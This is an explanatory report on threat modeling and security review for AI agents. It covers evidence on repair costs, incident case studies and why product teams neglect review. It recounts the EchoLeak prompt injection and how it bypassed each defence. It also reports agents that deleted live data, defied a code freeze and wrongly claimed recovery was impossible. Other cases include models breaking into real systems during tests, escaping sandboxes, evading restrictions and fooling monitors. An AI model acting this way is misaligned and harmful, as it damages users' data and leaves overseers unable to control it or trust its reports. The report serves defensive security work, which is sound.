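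This is good evidence against a universal 100-fold rule, but late fixes may still be expensive in some cases. The records stop before the software reached customers, so they exclude the cost of distributing a repair to existing users. The researchers also did not separate serious defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple documentation changes.

All the projects also used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work and then have colleagues inspect it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so the study can't show what happens to teams that skip early review. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern methods of this kind may be what keeps late fixes quick. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the process.

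### Design flaws and actions that nobody can undo

The median repair time may not reflect a few flaws that take much longer to fix. Suppose a project has 100 flaws that would each take 10 minutes to fix at the design stage. If 99 of them still take 10 minutes after launch and one takes 1,000, the median stays at 10 minutes, but the total rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,990.

Flaws in a product's basic structure are the most likely to follow this pattern. Menzies and colleagues accept that early architectural decisions may become too expensive to change. *Computer Things* cites research in which the flaws that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor system-wide performance. A team is more likely to catch such problems by reviewing the design than by reviewing individual pieces of code.

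Some of the mail assistant's flaws could be easy to fix and others hard. If the team forgot to block one type of image link, a developer could add it to the blocklist in minutes, before or after launch. A harder flaw to fix would be giving tools to the model that reads strangers' messages. Before anyone had written the code, the team could have removed that access mostly by changing a diagram. After launch, it would have to split the assistant in two, decide what information may pass between the parts and retest every feature that relies on the old arrangement.

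Data on repair times can also make delay seem to lengthen repairs more than it does, as a commenter on *Diseased disciplines* explains. Flaws that stay hidden for long tend to be in complicated code, which is harder to fix anyway, so a late repair may take longer for reasons other than the delay.

With an agent, delay can cause harm even if the repair is quick. Adding a check on outgoing recipients may take an afternoon whether it is done before or after launch, but it can't bring back private mail that the assistant has already sent. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 successful attacks a month, adding the check six months after launch would mean 1.2 expected thefts that an earlier check could have prevented. Studies of repair time don't measure this harm.

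A team arguing for early review of an agent should therefore avoid citing the 100-fold figure. It can make a better case by identifying which decisions would be hard to reverse and estimating how much damage the agent could do before someone noticed a flaw.

### What a convincing study would need

A company with many similar products could run a much stronger test than any of these. If it had 40 agentic products that regularly gained new features, it could randomly choose 20 teams to start threat modeling new features this year and have the other 20 start next year. All 40 would get the same training, code scanning and attack tests, and the same pressure from senior managers. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of threat modeling from the effects of these other changes, which isn't possible with Microsoft's figures.

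Staggering the start also helps separate the effect of threat modeling from changes that affect every product, such as a new kind of attack or a better underlying model. Suppose incidents fell from 50 to 20 a year in the first group and from 50 to 35 in the group still waiting. About 15 of the first group's 30 fewer incidents would probably have disappeared anyway, so the company could attribute the other 15 to threat modeling.

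The company would have to count incidents the same way for every product and adjust for usage, for example by reporting incidents per million tasks. It would also need equally good monitoring in both groups. Otherwise a team that added sensors because of its threat model could appear to have more incidents, as New York would have. People outside the product teams should decide what counts as an incident and how serious it was, without knowing which teams had used threat modeling.

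Incidents are rare, so a small study could easily miss a real benefit. At 0.2 incidents per product a month, five products would have about 12 in a year. If threat modeling halved that rate, five similar products that used it would have about 6, and chance could easily produce that gap. With 20 products in each group, the expected totals would be 48 and 24, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce if the incidents were independent. A single attack that worked on several products would make the results less certain, so the company might need more products or a longer trial.

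The researchers should also record which design changes each threat model led to and which incidents those changes could have prevented. If the teams that used threat modeling had fewer thefts of mail but had not changed how their products handled outgoing messages, the difference would probably have another cause, even if the teams had been chosen at random.

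## What incident reports show about threats that could have been foreseen

Incident reports can help show whether a team could have foreseen a threat, but they can't replace a controlled trial because they cover only products where something went wrong. For each case, it helps to ask what the team knew before release, whether the risk was already on a published list, which design change would have prevented the incident, and what the company changed afterwards.

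The main cases of 2025 and 2026 involve four kinds of failure: agents had more access than they needed, agents followed instructions in untrusted text, models behaved in ways nobody had planned for, and people misconfigured test environments. Most cases combine at least two.

### EchoLeak and the limits of foreseeing a threat

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack step by step. The email contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts private data into the web address of an image. The employee's app loads the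 image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had already built defences against each part of this attack.

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for instructions aimed at Copilot | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | The attack used a different link format, which puts the address on a separate line |
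| The app loaded images only from approved sites | One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request |

The team therefore knew about the threat and had tried to stop it. The threat was also on published lists. Reddy and Gujral match the attack's steps to several categories on OWASP's 2023 list, including prompt injection and excessive agency, although this is easier to do once the attack is known. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the attack an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

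The specific gaps were harder to foresee, but a reviewer could have found at least one of them. The list of approved sites was finite, so the reviewer could have checked whether each one would forward data to an address that an attacker chose. A stricter design would have stopped the app from automatically loading any address the model wrote. That would have blocked the leak however the attacker worded the email, though an employee could still have clicked a link.

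Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the vulnerability. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's recent changes strip images and the overlooked link format from incoming mail, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Attackers could still try other formats, and Reddy and Gujral warn that filters may miss encoded instructions.

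The threats a team can foresee also depend on when it releases its product. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft may have had no public example of an approved service passing on stolen data. By the time of the Superhuman leak in 2026, EchoLeak had provided one, which made the Google Forms route easier to anticipate.

### Replit and agents with access to live data

Replit sells a tool that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. The agent had direct access to it because the test and live versions of the app shared one database.

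SaaStr had told the agent to stop making changes, and its instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then claimed that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, who was building the app for SaaStr, recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation on the rollback feature, but according to SaaStr, the agent could not read that documentation.

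The Replit incident is the clearest case of a threat that a team could have foreseen. Replit itself had chosen to keep test and live data in a shared database. Users had been asking how to separate the two since at least January 2025, and one had complained that the agent made changes directly to their database. Excessive agency had been on OWASP's list since 2023. An accurate data flow diagram would have shown an arrow from the agent to the live database, and applying STRIDE there would have led the team to consider tampering and denial of service. A reviewer only needed to ask what would happen if the agent ran the wrong command, without predicting that it would ignore eleven warnings.

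Replit's main fix was the one such a review would probably have recommended. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development and live databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the live one. SaaStr says the announcement came within 72 hours, which suggests the change was manageable, although it doesn't show how much work it took to move existing apps. SaaStr also notes that the planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent returns to normal work.

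Other agents have since caused similar damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching could hardly have intervened in that time, so the protection has to be in place before the agent starts. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that another agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of television.

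Some accidents are harder to foresee from a diagram. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. A command that appears to delete files in one folder can therefore delete files in another. A reviewer would have to know about junctions and ask how the agent's tools handled them.

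Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells products for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the result, and a count of cases doesn't show what share of agents cause damage. The cases still support including accidents in a threat model.

### Anthropic's four test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It added a fourth incident in September, after a wider search. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open without either company knowing.

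| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
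| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real |

An agent that can attack computers is dangerous wherever it can find a connection, even if its intended targets are fictional. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that such a test might not get much scrutiny because a system containing only fictional targets can look low-risk. OWASP's agentic list already included tool misuse and misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same conduct, such as Opus 4.6 using a Slack token it had found.

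Testing whether the environments were isolated from the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. A review on paper could have required this test before each run, but only running the test could have revealed the open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the model as it works. It also recommends telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. A model wrongly told that there is no internet has a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

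In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have inferred so much from what they wrote about their own beliefs. It changed its explanation partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped its attack by itself in the original run but continued it in most of the reruns.

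This behaviour was harder to foresee than the open connection. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. In a simulated version that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is still high enough to make isolation necessary.

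A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it checks. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The checking agent in the camera purchase made a similar mistake when it accepted the merchant's explanation for a higher price. A monitor is more useful if it can also check facts that the model doesn't control, such as which addresses the computer is contacting.

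A correctly configured environment can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave a test environment, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. Reviewers could have asked what the models would be able to reach if the isolation failed, and how quickly someone would notice, even though they could not have identified that specific vulnerability.

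In another case from the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model created fake identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Checking the isolation would not have helped, so the testers needed limits on what the model could do online.

### What a review on paper could have caught

A paper review works best when the dangerous path is visible in the design. For each kind of failure, the table lists a question that a reviewer could have asked without hindsight.

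| Kind of failure | Question for the reviewer | Could the design have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much access | Can the agent change or delete live data? | Yes, in Replit's case |
| Untrusted input | Can a stranger's text reach a model that sees private data, and how could data get out? | Mostly, but the design might not show which link formats a filter misses |
| Faulty test set-up | What stops the agent from reaching the internet? | Only in part, because someone has to check the running system |
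| Unexpected model behaviour | What happens if the model ignores an instruction? | It could show the possible harm, but not how often the model would misbehave |

Tools supplied by outsiders raise a similar problem. Aviv and colleagues showed a vulnerability to lookalike tools in an experiment rather than a real incident. A reviewer could have found it from the design by asking who was allowed to add tools and how the agent told them apart. OWASP's agentic list already included attacks on agent protocols and the supply chain.

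Listing a threat is not enough if the response is weak. Microsoft had identified the threat behind EchoLeak, but its defences could still be bypassed. For a threat this serious, reviewers should also consider what would happen if each defence failed, and then have someone test the defences together.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Anyone who has read about EchoLeak can see that the Teams address was a weak point, but before the attack it was one detail among many in a large product. The mail assistant's small diagram alone produced 40 threats, and a team reviewing them doesn't know which one will later appear in the news.

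Incident reports leave out products that had the same weakness but came to no harm. Suppose 1,000 products let an agent change live data, and five of them lose data in a year. All five incident reports would mention the agent's access, but the other 995 products had it too. A team that noticed this weakness could have foreseen the loss and still thought it unlikely. The team should still have separated the agent's working database from the live one if doing so took little work.

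Evidence from before the event is the best protection against hindsight bias. Replit's shared database and the complaints about it predated the deletion, and Microsoft had built its defences before Aim Security bypassed them. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's models. The company had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but that doesn't mean its staff should have predicted that a model would publish malicious software while describing its surroundings as a simulation.

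Companies and critics may also have reasons to describe a failure as more or less foreseeable than it was. A company looks less careless if nobody could have foreseen the failure, while a firm that sells security products benefits if it looks obvious. Anthropic's revision shows that even a detailed first account can be wrong about the cause.

A fairer test would give reviewers the design as it stood before release, mixed with designs for similar products that had no incident, without telling them what happened. If eight out of ten reviewers listed the threat for the product that failed, the team could probably have foreseen it. If they listed it as often for the other products, the threat was still foreseeable, but it gave little indication of which product would fail.

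### How OWASP's ranking compares with recorded incidents

Many teams start their reviews from a published list, so it matters whether its order reflects what goes wrong in practice. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared experts' rankings of 20 risks with 6,639 labelled records. Both researchers help lead the OWASP project behind the list, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication. About 29 practitioners had rated each risk's importance. Three language models sorted the records into categories, and a statistical model estimated how common each risk was, allowing for labelling errors.

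The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 20 risks as urgent. By chance, they would agree on about 10. If they agree on 12, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, in which a large difference in rank lowers kappa more than a small one.

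Their result was also about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The two rankings might therefore agree moderately well, or no better than chance. Part of the uncertainty comes from having only 17 risks that the data could measure. The largest disagreements were these:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from records | 90% interval for the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4–18 |
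| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Attacks through tool connections | 7 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Use of AI as a weapon | 17 | 8 | 3–15 |

The experts may still be right despite these differences, because they rated importance, while the records measure how often something appears in public databases. A rare risk can deserve a high rank if it does great harm. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. They also argue that memory poisoning and attacks through tool connections are too new to have left much of a record.

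Errors in the labels make the comparison less certain. Of the records labeled as prompt injection, 93% belonged in that category, but only 13% did for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems use to look up related text. One person, Lambros, checked 1,200 records to create the answer key. His first judgment, made without seeing the models' labels, differed from their consensus 75% of the time, and he eventually overruled the consensus on 553 records. About 38% of the records he checked belonged to none of the 20 categories, but the main classifier assigned every record to a category.

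The high rank for misinformation rests on especially weak evidence. Much of it comes from 342 reports of harm by AI systems, for which the researchers had no measure of precision. For 16 of the 20 risks, they also had no direct measure of the reports' recall and assumed it was about 1%, so the model counted each recorded case of those risks as a sign of many unrecorded ones. Many of the misinformation records were about deepfakes, which could also have been classified as use of AI as a weapon.

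The researchers also had four language models, including the original three, relabel a set of evaluation records, and none gave a reliably better ranking. This is only weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model, because only one model was new, all four were well behind the strongest models available in 2026, and the researchers judged them against the same person's answers. A separate check is more worrying for teams that build agents, because the researchers reproduced only 26% of another OWASP group's labels when they applied their own to the 46 agent incidents that group had collected.

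The other 6,297 records came from software vulnerability databases, where an entry doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. EchoLeak qualifies for such a database although Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The records also leave out a lot. An accident like the Replit deletion might appear only among the harm reports, if at all. Some victims don't notice the incident at all. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the companies its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

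A team can still use OWASP's list to check for major risks it has missed, but it should set its own priorities. Prompt injection deserves a high priority in a mail assistant that reads strangers' messages, even though it ranks twelfth in the records. Memory poisoning matters only if the agent stores information between tasks.

A short list can also leave out threats that its own experts consider important. OWASP's August 2026 top ten has no separate entries for memory poisoning or attacks through tool connections, although the experts had ranked them fourth and seventh. A team that relies only on the top ten to review an agent could miss both, so it should also use OWASP's longer agentic list.

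## Why product teams leave review at the margin

Replit's users had been asking for separate test and live databases for about six months when the company's agent deleted SaaStr's data. People may know about a weakness long before it causes harm, but the product team also has features to build and a deadline to meet. Interviews with security staff and developers help explain why features and deadlines so often come first, though interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common a problem is.

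### The Dutch interviews

Sion and colleagues held their interviews between August 2022 and February 2023. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) reworked the findings into a research conference paper, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. All 13 interviewees worked in security at organisations with thousands of employees, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts.

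In most of these organisations, the security team had introduced threat modeling within the previous five or six years. Someone who had worked in penetration testing often led the effort. The security team advertises threat modeling through talks and workshops, then mostly waits for development teams to ask for a session. Interviewees preferred to keep sessions to about two hours. The developers attend with an architect, a facilitator from the security team and the product owner, who sets the team's priorities.

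Most interviewees wanted to persuade teams to take part. Some organisations required threat modeling for sensitive or critical applications, but interviewees feared that a general rule would turn it into form-filling. One predicted that under compliance requirements people would "just not write stuff down anymore". Interviewees also valued the sessions because they taught developers to think about threats, and a reluctant team might not learn to do this.

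For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed 11 security experts who worked on systems that combine software and machinery, such as cars. Eight had some way of keeping threat models up to date, but some participants updated them only as a formality, so that the system could pass to the next stage of development.

Still, the Dutch study is weak evidence that persuasion works better than a mandate. Most interviewees were advocates of threat modeling, and the researchers did not interview developers who had turned down a session or organisations that had given up on the practice. They also did not compare the results of voluntary and compulsory reviews. A voluntary system may mostly attract teams that are already careful. Flaws in Microsoft's products, by contrast, decreased under an executive mandate, though the company changed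 much else at the same time.

Timing was a problem whichever approach an organisation took. Nobody knew exactly what the product would include if a session came too early, and the system was too large to cover in the time available if it came too late. The architecture documents were rarely up to date, so people spent the start of a session correcting the diagram.

The security teams also had too few facilitators, and developers could not easily model threats without them. One facilitator thought that after a single session a team could do 95% of the work itself, but would miss the 5% that a security expert would notice. Some security teams had less time for new products because they were working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use. Participants also described exceptions, including a threat model that was made while an organisation was choosing software to buy and later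 prevented a ransomware attack.

After a threat modeling session, the development team usually decided what to do with the findings, and the security team followed up only on severe ones. Some teams ignored the recommendations because their product owner didn't find them "exciting enough right now". Penetration testers then tended to find the same problems. Managers rarely attended sessions or checked what happened afterwards, and those who wanted to check could misread a report without someone to explain it.

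Interviewees also struggled to show that threat modeling worked. One called its value "an article of faith". Another suggested comparing each threat model with the results of the next penetration test to see what the threat model had missed. That would help a team improve its reviews, but it would not show whether the reviews prevented incidents.

### Smaller teams and faster releases

Threat modeling is harder to schedule when a team releases software every few weeks. Verreydt and colleagues cite a study by Soares Cruzes and colleagues, which looked at a company with five such projects and found difficulties similar to those in the Netherlands. Verreydt and colleagues also cite Bernsmed and colleagues, who combined four studies and concluded that teams needed to fit threat modeling better into their normal development process. One Dutch interviewee called STRIDE cumbersome for short work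 cycles.

Some teams look for threats without a formal method. For *Threat Modelling and Vulnerability Assessment for IoT Solutions*, Parvanov, Tsagkidis and de Oliveira Neto interviewed eight practitioners associated with a Swedish consultancy that builds internet-connected devices. The practitioners regularly considered threats during development but applied no method consistently. One described the approach as "just common sense". A survey limited to formal threat modeling could miss this work, which also leaves little record for a new engineer to check.

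The available adoption figures come from Security Compass, which sells software for automating threat modeling. *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports a survey the company commissioned of 130 people, mostly in the United States, at firms with at least 500 developers. About 77% of respondents called threat modeling a top priority for the year. Among firms that did it, 45% did so for every release, 18% every year and 37% only for a product's first release.

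The respondents had described themselves as competent in secure coding standards, so other firms may do less threat modeling. Even among these respondents, there was a large gap between calling threat modeling a priority and repeating it. That gap matters most for agents that gain new tools after launch.

### What developers of agents say

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers building agentic products. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then described the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce and the controls the team had used. The table shows how many developers mentioned each obstacle.

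| Obstacle to reducing a risk | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls took extra engineering work | 22 |
| The risk belonged to another team or lay outside the developer's role | 15 |
| Mature controls did not exist | 13 |
| Controls made the agent less useful or accurate | 12 |
| The team had no good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| Other business priorities came first | 10 |
| There was too little time | 9 |

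These counts include only what developers mentioned in conversation, so a developer who didn't mention time pressure may still have felt it. All 35 developers had worked on reducing risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may pay less attention to risk.

One developer's agent depended on a tool that another team had built. The tool's code introduced a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to find a workaround. A data flow diagram would show the connection between the two teams' software, but it wouldn't give either team a reason to fix the vulnerability. Another developer said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulatory concerns as the organisation's responsibility.

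Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent it, rather than simply choosing the easiest problems. One such risk was an agent leaking a company's confidential data, which could happen in many ways. The developers tended to give low priority to harms that seemed far from the product's success.

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, engineers who build coding agents described a similar trade-off. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations and then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that everyone knew the agents were dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". In one production system, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another incident, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's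 home directory.

These teams also have more code to review than before. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to run to a few hundred lines and now came to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. So when a security reviewer asks a team to read the code carefully, the team already has a backlog created by AI tools.

Lyu and colleagues found one habit that could help. Many teams now define their tests before building a feature, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change has improved the agent. A team could add the results of a threat model to those tests. For the mail assistant, the threat "a stranger's email causes a forward" could become a test that runs after every change, alongside the tests of how well it summarises mail. The test would also run when the model's supplier releases an update. Interviewees said these updates could change an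 agent's behaviour even if the team had changed nothing.

Without a shared process, security depends on individuals. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, found that several were under pressure to ship quickly, which discouraged extra care. Some devised safeguards, such as restricting an assistant's permissions, but their organisations did not adopt or share them. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,303 agent instruction files, only 14.5% of which included security or governance constraints. Some projects whose files lacked them may have set limits through permissions instead, which would be safer than relying on written instructions.

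### Why the launch usually wins

Unlike a late launch, an incident that a review prevented is invisible to the company. In the illustrative risk estimate for the mail assistant, the unprotected version faces 10 attacks a month, each with a 2% chance of success. Its chance of getting through three months without a theft is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With the recommended controls, the chance is about 97%. A manager therefore can't tell from one quiet quarter whether the controls worked or the team was lucky.

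Verreydt and colleagues note that when an analysis finds nothing wrong, the report is short and people may feel they have gained little for their time. They suggest explicitly telling teams when their chosen protections are right, which security testers rarely do.

Another reason is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems are prone to fail when the people who protect them don't suffer from the failure. In one of their examples, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had less reason to take complaints seriously.

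A calculation with invented costs shows how this could affect the mail assistant. The recommended controls would cut expected thefts from 2.4 a year to 0.12. Suppose the controls cost $60,000 a year and each theft causes $50,000 of harm, $10,000 of it to the company and the rest to users and the people who write to them.

| | Harm prevented a year | Cost of controls | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
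| Everyone affected | $114,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 gain |
| The company alone | $22,800 | $60,000 | $37,200 loss |

The controls are worth having, but a company that counted only its own losses would leave them out. The IBM interviews fit this account. Eleven developers prioritized risks that could bring legal or financial penalties, and 13 prioritized risks that might put users off. In both cases, harm to others would also hurt the company. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which developers leave security to vaguely worded prompts or to end users who can't fully assess the risk.

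Reviewers also often lack the power to act on what they find. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They write mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced models, but the distinction also fits the Dutch organisations. There, the facilitator understood the risk best but could only explain it to the product owner, who could then decide that the team should work on something else.

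Late reviews make this worse. Some Dutch teams asked for a session when they needed a finished threat model within two weeks. By then the design was complete, so the facilitator might find a problem that the team could not realistically fix. Menzies and colleagues found that most late fixes took little extra time, so a problem found late isn't always slow to fix. But a late review can leave a team with only small repairs to make, which makes the review look less useful and gives the team less reason to start earlier next time.

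Competition adds to the pressure. Some experts interviewed by Jamil and colleagues complained of a "publish now and fix later" culture. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers of AI companies probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety, and that start-ups with large losses must keep growing to retain their investors. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but a start-up selling a mail assistant could face the same pressure. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

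Competition can also favour security if customers know what to ask for. One IBM developer gave high priority to keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always asked about it. A company choosing a mail assistant for its staff might ask the same question, but an individual user probably couldn't judge the answer.

### What happens to people who object

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studied responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as unfair or harmful systems. It found that technology companies judged employees partly on launch deadlines and product metrics, so someone who stalled a product over an ethical concern could put a promotion at risk. Several participants worried about being recorded, quoted or identified, especially if they still worked in the industry. One participant, who had started the ethics work at a previous company and then left, described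 the unreasonable pressure of having to bring teams bad news.

Unclear roles and resistance from colleagues add to the strain on practitioners. In interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), practitioners said work was missed because nobody was sure whose job it was, and a few described stress. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) felt exhausted and discouraged after colleagues repeatedly put off their concerns about fairness or dismissed them as impractical.

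The employees who agreed to speak to researchers may have had unusually bad experiences, or those with the worst experiences may have been too afraid to take part. Security reviewers may also have an easier time than these employees, because a penetration tester can demonstrate an attack, whereas people may disagree about whether a system is unfair. But a reviewer who works from a design has no working attack to show, and a developer who asks to postpone a launch has the same deadline as the rest of the team. A company that depends on individuals to speak up should expect to hear fewer warnings than its staff could give.

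### The product team's case against review

Product teams have reasonable complaints about security reviews, starting with the time they take. A two-hour session is short, and staff in New York completed their plans in an average of 37 minutes. But the student teams at Leuven spent about 25 hours on a fairly simple design. Neither figure includes waiting for a facilitator or making the changes afterwards. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found that human evaluation was still the check companies trusted, and also a bottleneck in deploying agents. The study covered agents that help develop software, but a product team waiting for a security reviewer could have the same problem.

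Teams also complain about long lists of unlikely threats. The evidence is mixed. Precision was below 50% in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment but about 80% at Leuven. Even a correct threat can be too unlikely or too minor to deserve a developer's time. One Dutch interviewee considered automatically opening a ticket for every threat a tool found, but then imagined the team facing 10,000 tickets.

The complaint that security controls block useful features is also partly right. An IBM developer said that limiting an agent's tools made it less valuable. In tests by Kravchenko and colleagues, an agent completed far fewer tasks when a system blocked unsafe actions without suggesting alternatives. A reviewer who can only reject features may therefore restrict the product more than the threat requires.

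Some controls may also be unreliable. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried about inconsistent controls, many of which used language models themselves. One said such a control added "another point of failure". This is one more reason to prefer limits that ordinary code can enforce.

The hardest complaint to answer is that nobody has shown how many incidents threat modeling prevents. A team knows roughly what it will lose by delaying launch, but has to take the benefit largely on trust. Skipping a full review could be sensible for a product that only reformats text and has no access to private data. The case for skipping it is much weaker for an agent that can delete records or send mail. The team can quickly sort that agent's tools by what they can read and change, even if it isn't convinced that a longer review would be worthwhile.

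### Changes a company can make

Companies have several ways to make review more useful or harder to ignore. These methods solve different problems, so they work better together than alone.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A trained security champion in each team | Too few facilitators | The champion shares the team's deadline |
| A named person who accepts the risk | Nobody owns the decision | Signing can become a formality |
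| Pre-approved tools and permissions | Repeated reviews and extra engineering work | Safe tools can be dangerous together |
| Deeper review for agents with more access | A long queue for reviewers | Someone may underestimate what an agent can reach |
| A first draft written by software | Slow preparation | Someone has to remove irrelevant threats |

A security champion is a developer with extra training who leads reviews within a product team. The Dutch interviews suggest that champions could help, because the central teams couldn't attend every session and most developers lacked the confidence to work alone. One organisation hired an outside expert to introduce threat modeling, and an employee who shadowed the expert for three months found it very helpful. The study did not compare teams with and without a champion. Verreydt and colleagues also cite Weir and colleagues' evaluation of a related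 approach, security workshops for developers, which examined whether product managers became more engaged and whether developers could produce threat assessments. Neither outcome shows that incidents fell.

The champion would still need someone with authority to act on the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company can still reverse the decision. Under their proposal, one identifiable person is responsible for the decision, and a supervisor keeps objectors' names private so that junior employees can object without retaliation. For the mail assistant, the product manager would accept by name the estimated 0.01 thefts a month that the design still allows, which would give them a personal reason to consider harm to users.

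The company would then have to judge the owner fairly. If it punished every bad outcome, owners would refuse all risky features, even useful ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging owners by whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. They also want organisations to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, and to show that someone has used or tested the authority to stop a system. Nobody has evaluated the proposal as a whole, but a company could start counting changed decisions with very little work.

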